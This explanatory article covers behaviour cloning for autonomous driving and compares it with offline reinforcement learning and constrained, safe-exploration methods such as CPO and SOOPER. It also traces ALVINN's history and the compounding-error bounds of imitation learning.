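# Behaviour cloning where practice is dangerous or costly: driving and other safety-critical tasks

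## What behaviour cloning is and why it is used where practice is dangerous

Behaviour cloning (BC) builds a controller from recordings of an expert. The expert performs a task, such as driving a car or guiding a robot arm, while the machine records its sensor readings and the expert's actions. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a function that reproduces the expert's action from the sensor readings. The learner never acts while it learns. BC is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from an expert's example, and has been used in driving since the late 1980s. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists several successes of BC, including a small drone that flew down a forest trail, a car that steered itself through traffic on local roads using one front camera, and robot arms that learned tasks of several steps.

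The main alternative to BC is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the learner tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. An RL learner learns partly from its failures, which in a car can be crashes. BC learns from recorded demonstrations instead, and most arguments for using it in driving start from that difference.

### A car that learns to keep its lane

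A car that only has to stay in its lane on a motorway might receive a camera image and a speed reading ten times a second. The policy is the rule that turns these into a steering angle. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, which textbooks write as θ. If *s* stands for what the car observes, the policy's steering angle is π_θ(*s*).

A demonstration is a recording of what a human driver observed and did. One hour of driving, recorded ten times a second, yields 36,000 pairs, each containing an image and a steering angle.

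Torabi and colleagues define interaction as the time steps at which the learner executes an action in its environment and observes the result. For the lane-keeping car, this means letting a half-trained policy steer. A human steered throughout the recordings, so learning from them involves no interaction.

The last term is reward, the score that RL maximises and BC does not use. An engineer might award one point for every second the car stays near the centre of the lane and subtract a hundred for touching the barrier. Somebody has to write this formula, and a policy can maximise it without doing what the engineer wanted.

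### The objective and the procedure

Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, write the goal of imitation as a sum of errors to minimise. With the recorded action standing in for the expert's own decision rule, which nobody can inspect when the expert is human, the sum is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s),\, a\big)$$

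Here 𝒟 is the set of recordings, τ is one recording, *a* is the action the expert took on observing *s*, and ℓ is a loss, a measure of how far apart two actions are. The simplest loss is the squared difference, which *Expert or not?* (2025) gives as the standard choice. If the human steered three degrees left and the policy's output is one degree left, that moment adds four to the sum. Torabi and colleagues use a version in which the policy outputs a probability for every possible action and training raises the probability of the recorded ones. The two versions have the same solution when the policy's distribution over actions is a bell curve of fixed width.

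The sum includes only situations that the human driver reached. Changing θ changes the predicted steering angles but not the images, so the whole computation can be done far from any road. The loss also does not account for consequences, so a one-degree error adds the same amount to the loss on an empty straight as it does beside a concrete barrier.

Squared error has a further weakness when several actions are equally good. Suppose a box lies in the lane, and half the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right. The steering angle with the smallest total squared error is the average of the two, which steers the car straight into the box. In their survey of learned driving systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this averaging as a reason newer policies output a set of candidate paths or a probability distribution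 over them.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) reduces behaviour cloning to four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss, and minimise that loss. Real projects spend much of their effort on the first step. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), for example, uses about 200,000 traffic scenes that the robotaxi company Waymo has released for research. Each scene lasts nine seconds, with ten readings a second. The data record where vehicles went but not how the pedals or steering wheel were used, so Guillen-Perez computed the acceleration and steering angle that would have moved a simulated car from each recorded position to the next. He then clipped values outside physical limits and put all inputs on a common scale.

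Guillen-Perez then trained three networks of increasing sophistication to predict acceleration and steering, and for the best of them he gave rare actions extra weight in the loss. After training, an engineer compares the policy's predictions with what the human did in recordings held back from training. This is called open-loop evaluation because the predictions don't control the vehicle. The policy operates the wheel and pedals only at deployment, when each action determines what it observes next.

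### What each method needs

Torabi and colleagues give two reasons to avoid interaction. First, every trial takes time, and some learners need new trials for each new task. Second, trials can be dangerous. They write that cars learning on city streets "might endanger lives or lead to costly damage due to crashes".

The amount of practice RL needs makes the danger worse. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that RL in driving often requires millions of interactions, and Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that it often requires billions. At ten decisions a second, a million interactions take about 28 hours of driving, and a billion take more than three years of nonstop driving. A learner that starts from nothing would also steer more or less at random for the first part of that time.

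Other methods avoid some of these problems but have their own drawbacks. Offline RL learns from a fixed set of recordings that include rewards. DAgger lets the learner act, has an expert label the situations it reaches with the right action, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Simulator training moves the trial and error into software.

| Method | Demonstrations | Reward | Live interaction | Expert on call | Faithful simulator |
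|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| RL on the real machine | No | Yes | Yes, a great deal | No | No |
| Offline RL | Recordings, expert or not | Yes, at every step | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes, to begin with | No | Yes, the learner acts | Yes | No |
| RL in a simulator | No | Yes | In simulation only | No | Yes |

The rows describe the methods separately, but engineers combine them. Rowe and colleagues, for instance, run DAgger inside a simulator with a second program as the expert. Constrained RL adds explicit safety limits to trial and error, but it still belongs in the second row when the practice takes place on a real machine.

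Behaviour cloning (BC) needs only demonstrations, and ordinary driving supplies them. Guan and colleagues call BC the most scalable source of supervision because logs of human driving are abundant, while interactive trials in safety-critical situations are scarce. A team with a fleet of instrumented cars can train a first policy without writing a reward, building a simulator or paying experts to label mistakes. Training this way exposes people only to the risks of ordinary human driving.

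Behaviour cloning needs logs that include the actions taken. A car can log its own steering, but a video of someone else's car shows where it went without recording how the driver turned the wheel. Torabi and colleagues designed an algorithm for learning from such videos. The learner first tries random actions to find out what change each one produces, then uses this knowledge to infer the actions missing from the video. This requires some practice, but it can happen beforehand and in a safer place.

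BC is not the right choice everywhere. Gammelli and colleagues advise that RL may work better where samples are easy to collect, as they are with a good simulator, and that imitation may disappoint where the expert is inconsistent. BC is still useful in those cases as a baseline, because without its result an engineer could not tell that something was wrong with the data or with a more elaborate algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it as the first baseline in any study of offline RL. It explains that if the more elaborate algorithm fails to beat BC, the recordings may lack the information needed to improve on the people who made them, or the algorithm may have fitted its value estimates to noise.

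### Why offline RL has not replaced it

Offline RL also learns without interaction, so the danger of practice is no reason to prefer either it or BC. It even seems to have an advantage, because it takes consequences into account. Most offline methods estimate a value function, Q(*s*, *a*), which is the total future reward expected after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The policy then favours high-value actions, whether or not the recorded driver took them.

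The trouble lies in the actions that nobody took. Motorway recordings contain almost no full-lock swerves at speed, so the estimate of Q for such a swerve is a guess. If the guess happens to be too high, the policy will choose the swerve because of the error, and with no interaction nothing corrects it. Offline methods therefore hold the policy back. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used algorithm, lowers the estimated value of actions that are absent from the data. Another, TD3+BC, maximises

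$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

The second term is the BC loss, and λ sets the weight of the value estimate relative to it. Offline RL of this type therefore includes BC as a component. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the recorded actions are mediocre, the BC term limits performance by pulling the policy towards them.

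When the extra machinery pays is the subject of Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* They derive upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy, for tasks in which the total reward of a run is at most one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$\text{BC: } (C^*-1)H + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

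*H* is the effective length of the task in steps, |*S*| is the number of possible situations and *N* is the number of recorded steps. *C*\* measures how poorly the recordings cover what an ideal policy would do, and equals one when an ideal expert made them. The first BC term does not contain *N*, so adding more recordings of mediocre driving only makes the policy copy that driving more exactly. Both offline RL terms shrink as data accumulate. With recordings from an ideal expert, the first BC term is zero, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can then improve on what remains in the worst case.

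Their conditions favouring offline RL relax that case. Offline RL can outperform BC even on expert data if the starting situations at deployment differ from those in the recordings, or if the task has few critical states, where only a handful of actions will work. In a wide, empty lane many steering angles are acceptable, and offline RL can learn this from the reward, while BC keeps copying the angle the human chose. In a narrow gap beside roadworks this advantage disappears. The third condition is a long task with noisy recordings. If the data include an expert's errors and cover the important situations well enough, the shortfall of offline RL can grow with the square root of the task's length, whereas that of BC on clean data grows in proportion to the length.

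Experiments on three robot-manipulation tasks support this. The figures are success rates, and the noisy and expert data sets were the same size.

| Task | BC, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

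Without tuning, offline RL performed about as well as BC or worse. It outperformed BC after careful tuning, which Kumar and colleagues did without further interaction, and did so by a wide margin when the data contained failures. Its advantage was smaller on recordings of humans, which are the data most like driving logs. In four tasks for a robot hand, tuned CQL did better than BC at hammering (78.1% to 71.0%) and worse at opening a door (79.1% to 86.3%). The two scored almost the same on the pen task, and both scored zero at moving an object to a target. Each figure comes from only three training runs, with a spread of several points, so these results do not show which method is better.

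The large gains in the last column raise the question of where the failures would come from in driving. Kumar and colleagues suggest running a scripted controller or a cloned policy and storing what happens. That is easy with a robot arm over a tray, but on a road it is the practice that BC was meant to avoid. The noisy data would have to come from simulation or from artificially shifting the car's recorded position.

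Guillen-Perez compared CQL with behaviour cloning for driving, training both on the same Waymo recordings. He ran the CQL policy and the best cloned policy, which used the same type of network, in a simulator on 1,000 unseen scenes. The cloned policy succeeded in 17.3% of scenes and collided in 31.1%, while the CQL policy succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%.

That is a large gap, but there are reasons not to generalise it to all BC. Both policies learned from the same recordings, but the CQL policy also learned from a hand-designed reward, which favoured progress along the route and penalised harsh manoeuvres and any approach that left less than 2.5 seconds to a collision with the vehicle ahead. The cloned policy had no such information about collisions. It was also weak. It failed in more than four out of five scenes, although each came from a nine-second recording, and Guillen-Perez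 reports that it had overfitted its training data. This work, by a single independent researcher on one data set, shows that offline RL with a good reward can beat a plausible BC baseline by a wide margin, but not how a stronger clone would have performed. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) also reports an advantage for offline RL. Its policy, which drove from camera images alone and was trained on data from a simulator, had substantially fewer collisions and better route completion than imitation methods.

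*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, on a standard collection of offline benchmarks, BC alone performs comparably to many popular offline RL methods when its policy can represent several distinct good actions. Part of the weakness that people attributed to imitation apparently came from the averaging problem in the example of the box in the lane. The choice between BC and offline RL also depends on the recordings. *Expert or not?* notes that BC can do badly on mixed-quality data, from which offline RL can combine the useful stretches. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) observes that offline RL suits large and possibly suboptimal data sets better than typical robotics data, where successful demonstrations are easier to curate.

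A team with plentiful recordings of competent driving may get a better policy from offline RL, but the team would have to design a reward and keep the value estimates from going wrong. BC needs neither a reward nor value estimates, which is enough to explain why teams try it first, even where they expect to improve on it later.

### Safe training and safe deployment

In 2026 BC is still the main way to train end-to-end driving, in which one learned system covers everything from the sensors to the planned path. Rowe and colleagues write in June that cloning human driving logs "remains the dominant training paradigm", and *DriveZero* (2026), from September, describes most existing systems as imitators of human logs. Both papers propose alternatives to BC, so their authors have some reason to present it as the standard method. But Guan and colleagues, who propose no rival method, also find in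 their survey of work up to June that imitation of human or expert trajectories is the dominant source of supervision. All three papers describe published research, and the survey leaves out proprietary systems whose makers disclose too little, so the papers are weaker evidence about what car companies run in their vehicles.

BC avoids the danger of practice only during training, so its popularity is not evidence that it is safe. Torabi and colleagues' warning concerns a car that is still learning as it drives through a city. BC keeps that car off the streets, but after training the engineers put a car there with a policy that has never controlled anything.

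A low loss on the recordings is poor evidence that a policy will act safely once deployed. Guillen-Perez's best clone predicted the human's next action accurately but still collided in almost a third of the simulated scenes. The loss measures errors in situations a human driver reached, while a deployed policy must act in situations produced by its own earlier actions. Gammelli and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate until the machine is in situations its training data hardly cover, leading to "potentially catastrophic failures".

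Behaviour cloning is safe during training because the policy does not act, but this also leaves the policy poorly prepared to recover from its own mistakes. A learner that practises, even in a simulator, encounters the results of its mistakes and can learn to recover from them, whereas a cloned policy's training data contain only the recoveries that human drivers happened to need. Xu and colleagues call imitation a "policy bootstrapper" because it gives a strong starting point for normal driving but cannot by itself enforce safety over a long drive once conditions depart from the data. Evidence that the policy is safe to deploy has to come from closed-loop evaluation, in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. Running the first such evaluation on a public road would reintroduce the danger that behaviour cloning avoided during training.

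## Achiam et al. 2017: trial-and-error learning under safety limits

Constrained RL adds safety limits to trial and error to address the problem of safe exploration, which means trying actions with unknown results without causing harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO, the first general-purpose algorithm for this problem with a guarantee for every policy it tries during training. The paper contains no behaviour cloning, and the policy learns entirely from its own trials. CPO therefore shows the drawbacks of live learning even when safety is part of the algorithm.

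Achiam and colleagues start with the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Ordinary RL lets the arm try any movement, including ones that could damage it or the plant, or injure people working nearby. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test tasks for safe exploration, uses the same example and adds that the arm might begin by flailing at random. A factory can put a barrier around the arm or shut it down when someone comes close, but neither is possible for a car learning in traffic.

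### Separating the cost from the reward

A Markov decision process describes a task by its situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second score, the cost, and a limit on it. The learner has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_t\Big]\le d$$

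*R* and *C* are the reward and cost at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, a number just below one, makes later steps count for less. 𝔼 is the average over many runs, and *d* is the limit. For the robot arm, the reward might count assembled products, and the cost might be one for every step the arm spends too close to a person.

An engineer could instead subtract a penalty for danger from the reward. OpenAI illustrates the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car maximises its income by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the engineer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

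Someone still has to write the cost function, and critics object that this only moves the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from one formula to another. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reply that a cost is easier to reuse, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. An engineer can also tighten an explicit limit on the cost, which behaviour cloning does not have.

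### One CPO update

At the start of each update, CPO runs the current policy and records what happens. In the experiments, each run lasted 50,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the task. CPO uses these recordings to estimate the policy's current cost and two gradients. The first, *g*, is the direction of change in the network's parameters θ that increases reward fastest, and the second, *b*, is the direction that increases cost fastest.

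CPO then looks for the change that gains the most reward without breaking the limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)-d+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

The first condition keeps the predicted cost of the new policy at or below *d*. The second defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be usable. Policies are close if they give each action similar probabilities, averaged over the situations the current policy visits. The matrix *H* is used to measure this, and δ sets the size of the region. Without this limit, the algorithm could jump to a policy that reaches situations absent from the recordings, where its gradients are unreliable.

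Because the solution is approximate, CPO checks it against the recorded data and shortens the step until the estimated cost satisfies the limit. Sometimes an earlier step has left the policy so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region satisfies it. CPO then uses one update as a recovery step, moving the policy in the direction that most reduces cost, regardless of reward.

The algorithm can detect that a policy is too dangerous, and take a recovery step, only after the policy has acted. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 50,000 steps are about 83 minutes of driving.

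### How much the guarantee allows

If CPO solved its step exactly, the cost of the new policy would satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The fraction is the slack, the amount by which the policy may exceed the limit in the worst case. Taking one action from the new policy and then going back to the old one changes the expected cost by some amount in each situation, and ε is the largest such change.

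With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is 0.141 × 0.99 × ε / 0.0001, or about 1,400ε. If each step costs either zero or one, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. Keeping the slack under one unit of cost would require ε to be below about 0.0007. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the slack about 5,600ε and the highest possible total 200.

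A bound this loose can't certify that a car or a robot arm is safe, although it describes the worst case and actual violations may be much smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would, in theory, satisfy the limit without any violation, but rejected it for practical use because its steps would be too small. In most of their experiments, they instead added a safety margin to CPO. A small network predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and the algorithm also counted that chance toward the safety limit.

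### The experiments

All the experiments took place in simulation. In the Circle task, an agent earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower strip. In Gather, it collected green apples and had to avoid red bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot called an ant, and a simple humanoid, which attempted only Circle. Achiam and colleagues repeated each point-mass experiment with five random seeds and the others with ten.

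Achiam et al. compared constrained policy optimisation (CPO) with three alternatives. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) uses the same kind of update without a cost limit. It exceeded the limits, which confirmed that the tasks rewarded unsafe behaviour. Primal-dual optimisation raises a penalty when the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The third method subtracted a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 from the reward for each unit of cost.

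CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at it in the two point-mass tasks. Primal-dual optimisation usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. On Circle, the ant's cost spiked when it learned to run, around update 350, because the penalty could not rise as fast as the ant's behaviour changed. Starting with a very high penalty kept the point mass within the limit, but could sharply reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. With a penalty of 1, the ant accumulated huge costs on Circle, and with a penalty of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

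These results are good evidence for using limits rather than penalties, but the method needs a lot of practice. The ant acted for 100,000 steps per update on Circle, so 350 updates took 35 million steps. A car making ten decisions a second would have to drive continuously for almost six weeks to make that many.

### What a limit on average cost leaves out

CPO limits the average cost over many runs, so individual accidents can still happen. In the point-mass version of Gather, the limit was 0.1 and each bomb added a cost of one, so a policy that hit one bomb in every ten runs would comply. The average is also the same whether a hundred runs have a cost of one each or one run has a cost of 100 and the other 99 have none. If the cost measures the severity of collisions, the second case could include a death.

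Setting the limit to zero does not fully solve this, because the algorithm still has to learn which actions are dangerous. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that a learner must fail a few times if its only warning is the failure itself. Their method trains a network to overestimate the probability of failure and rejects actions that look too risky. In simulated robot tasks, it reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods, but quite a few failures remained even with the permitted probability set to zero. Their bound for each update contains the same slack term as CPO's.

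CPO also needs a first policy that already satisfies the limit, which a newly initialised network would not do on a road. Its recovery step can correct a policy that breaks the limit, but the machine operates outside the limit until then. Bharadhwaj and colleagues met a version of this problem with a simulated four-legged robot. Walking was so hard to learn that they started every method from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

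### Violations during training

Two years after the CPO paper, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested CPO on 18 harder simulated tasks. In each task, one of three robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles, whose layout changed in every run. The safety limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. They compared CPO with two standard RL algorithms, TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), each tested with no limit and with an adaptive penalty much like the one in primal-dual optimisation. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO with no limit.

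| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO, adaptive penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO, adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO earned much of the reward but finished well over the limit, while the adaptive penalties came close to meeting it. This reversed the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors. On the four-legged robot, CPO ended slightly further over the limit than PPO trained without one. The adaptive penalties kept that robot close to the limit, but it earned almost no reward.

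The comparison is not entirely fair to CPO, because Ray and colleagues left out the network that predicted unsafe states. They also used only three random seeds per task and tuned the algorithms by hand. The figures are from 2019, so they are weak evidence about the best methods today.

Training within the safety limit still allows many unsafe steps. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps each, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps. The four-legged robot trained for 100 million steps and would be allowed 2.5 million unsafe ones. Ray and colleagues add that algorithms such as CPO, which neither build a model of the world nor reuse old recordings, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

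### Starting from a cautious policy

A learner needs to take fewer risks if it can already do the task cautiously. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes an early method that looks for improvements by making small random changes to demonstrated behaviour, and returns to that behaviour when a risk function detects an unfamiliar situation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) likewise suggests using demonstrations to create a baseline policy and limiting how far exploration can stray from it.

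Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, turned this idea into an algorithm, SOOPER, with a stronger guarantee than CPO's. SOOPER starts with a policy prior, which performs poorly but keeps within the cost limit, *d*. It also trains several networks to model how the machine moves, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the run to a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the machine takes the action and then hands control to the prior. If the sum is below *d*, the machine takes the action; otherwise the prior acts. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the new policy could act if the estimate were 5, for a total of 9, but the prior would take over if it were 7, for a total of 11.

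The new policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes harm nobody. A simulated run ends wherever the prior would have taken over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. This rewards the new policy for avoiding a takeover whenever it can safely do better than the prior.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies the cost limit in every episode of training, without the large slack term in CPO's bound. The proof needs strong assumptions. The prior must stay within the limit under all machine dynamics consistent with what the engineers know at the start. The model's margins of error must also contain the true dynamics, which must be smooth, with known bounds. The limit still applies to average cost, and they leave limits on particular states to future work.

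SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks in which the prior policy had trained on slightly wrong physics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five, and performed at least as well as any other method that did. It then learned on a real remote-controlled race car, starting with a prior policy from a simulator. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, it learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

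Live learning on hardware is therefore possible within a safety limit, at least for a small car in an enclosed arena. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched tyres and still complied with the limit. Such contact would be much more serious with a person in the arena.

### Could a cloned policy be the prior?

The priors in these experiments came from simulators or offline RL, including one trained on about ten minutes of recordings from the real car. None was a behaviour clone, but Wendl and colleagues list learning from demonstrations among the ways to obtain a prior, and BC could supply one from recordings of cautious drivers.

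The clone could also serve as the new policy's starting point. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues kept the clone as the fallback but made the new policy learn from scratch, and it failed to master the task within 200 episodes. A new policy that started as a copy of the clone succeeded. When they replaced the fallback with a hand-written braking rule, the robot stayed within the safety limit but learned more slowly.

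It is difficult to show that the clone keeps within the limit. SOOPER's guarantee would not cover a clone that collides as often as Guillen-Perez's did. Driving logs don't label costs and may contain few accidents, so a clone's cost is hard to estimate before it drives. An engineer would need a simulator or supervised tests to estimate it, and BC would lose part of its advantage.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) considers an idealised imitator that exactly reproduces the policies behind a set of safe demonstrations. This imitator is safe as long as the task and surroundings stay the same. But when every demonstration turned left or right, it could not drive straight, and policies copied from defensive drivers did not carry over to a setting with aggressive drivers. A cloned prior would therefore have to come from demonstrations of the same task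 in much the same conditions.

One response is to build the limits into imitation. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) follow each ordinary imitation step with several steps that move the network's actions towards the nearest ones that satisfy the limits. Under certain conditions, violations disappear in the long run, but only in the situations used for training. Those conditions did not hold in their autonomous racing test. The benefit there came from data collected during training, which strict BC does not collect.

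The other response is to accept a clone that may be unsafe and correct it during RL. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) warn in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* that the usual method of imitating first and then improving through RL does not ensure that every learning episode satisfies the limits. Each update of their algorithm raises the reward, then pulls the policy back towards the baseline, and finally moves it to the nearest policy that satisfies the cost limit. When cost rises or reward falls, the algorithm lets the policy move further from the baseline, so a bad demonstration does not hold it back indefinitely.

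Across five control tasks, one of which started from a human driving demonstration, Yang and colleagues report a tenth as many violations as earlier safe RL methods and 40% more reward on average. That is a large improvement for a learner with an imperfect teacher, but a learner training on a road would still commit the remaining violations there.

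## ALVINN and how small driving errors accumulate

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into the problem of accumulating errors in the late 1980s with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Later researchers worked out how fast such errors can accumulate, under assumptions that driving only partly meets.

Pomerleau trained the first ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than on a human's driving because, as he explains in *ALVINN*, real images covering a wide range of conditions would have been difficult to collect. The network steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. But multi-lane and off-road driving would have needed a far more complex scene generator, and a network trained on gentle artificial bends performed poorly on sharper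 real ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore had the network learn from a human driver instead.

The new network was tiny by present standards, with about 5,000 connections. It received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed the 960 values through five intermediate units, and activated 30 output units that stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove at roughly 4 miles per hour for five minutes while a computer adjusted the connections to reproduce the person's steering. The network could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road not in its training data. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

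### Why good driving contains almost no recoveries

The human driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of the van steering back after drifting towards the edge. When the network drove, its own steering sometimes made the van drift, which produced images unlike any in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

Pomerleau rejected the obvious remedy of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have to switch learning off while the driver steered off course and switch it back on for the return, or the network would learn to swerve as well. The driver would also have to swerve in many settings, which would take time and be dangerous in traffic.

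Instead, Pomerleau made the off-centre views in software, computing 14 more images from each camera image. These showed the road as it would have looked if the van had been up to 0.6 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The software treated the ground as flat, so it could work out which point on the road each pixel showed and where that point would appear from the new position.

Each new image also needed a new steering label. Pomerleau assumed that the human was heading for a point in the middle of the road that the van would reach in two to three seconds. From the shifted position, the correct action is the arc that leads to the same point. Suppose the point is a distance *l* ahead, and driving straight on for that distance would leave the van a distance *d* to one side of it. The radius of the arc is then

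$$r=\frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}$$

If the van is moved half a metre to the left on a straight road and the target is 30 metres ahead, *d* is 0.5 metres and the turning radius *r* is about 900 metres, which is a gentle turn to the right. The network can learn this correction even though the human driver never made it.

Shifting a camera image to make an artificial one leaves a strip at the edge that the camera never recorded. The first program filled this strip by smearing nearby pixels sideways, and the length of the smear was a strong clue to the correct steering direction. The network came to depend on this clue and drove poorly on real images, which have no smear. Filling the strip along the direction of the road instead cut the average steering error on 100 test images by 37%.

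Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 metres of bicycle path at 4 miles per hour. The first, trained only on the original images, soon steered the van off the right-hand side. The second, trained with shifted images as well, kept the van on the path, on average 28.9 centimetres right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. The third also used a varied store of 200 training images, which reduced these figures to 2.7 and 14.8 centimetres.

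The first network failed partly because its training data lacked examples of recovery. Its training run also ended in a long right-hand bend, and Pomerleau attributes the network's drift to overlearning that bend. The test is therefore better evidence for the value of varied training data in general than for the value of recovery examples in particular.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a drive

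Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put an upper limit on the total harm these errors can do. Suppose a drive lasts *T* steps, and at each step the policy either matches the expert or makes a mistake. Let ε be the chance of a mistake per step, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. Each step receives a penalty between zero and one, with one given to a bad step, such as driving outside the lane.

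Until its first mistake, the clone does exactly what the expert would have done, so it stays in the expert's situations. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate on the situations the expert reaches at that step. After the mistake, the clone may be somewhere the recordings never covered. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every remaining step is bad. Counting step *t* itself, there are *T* − *t* + 1 of them, so the expected extra cost is at most

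$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake could occur, and the other from the number of steps that mistake could spoil.

One minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives *T* = 600. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360 bad steps, or 36 seconds. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be 600 × 0.001 = 0.6.

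The bound of 360 is generous. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, the sum on the left is about 180. For a car that never recovers and makes mistakes independently, the exact expected number is 149, and 45% of drives contain at least one mistake. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound. Beyond 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, the bound exceeds the number of steps in the drive, so it is no longer informative.

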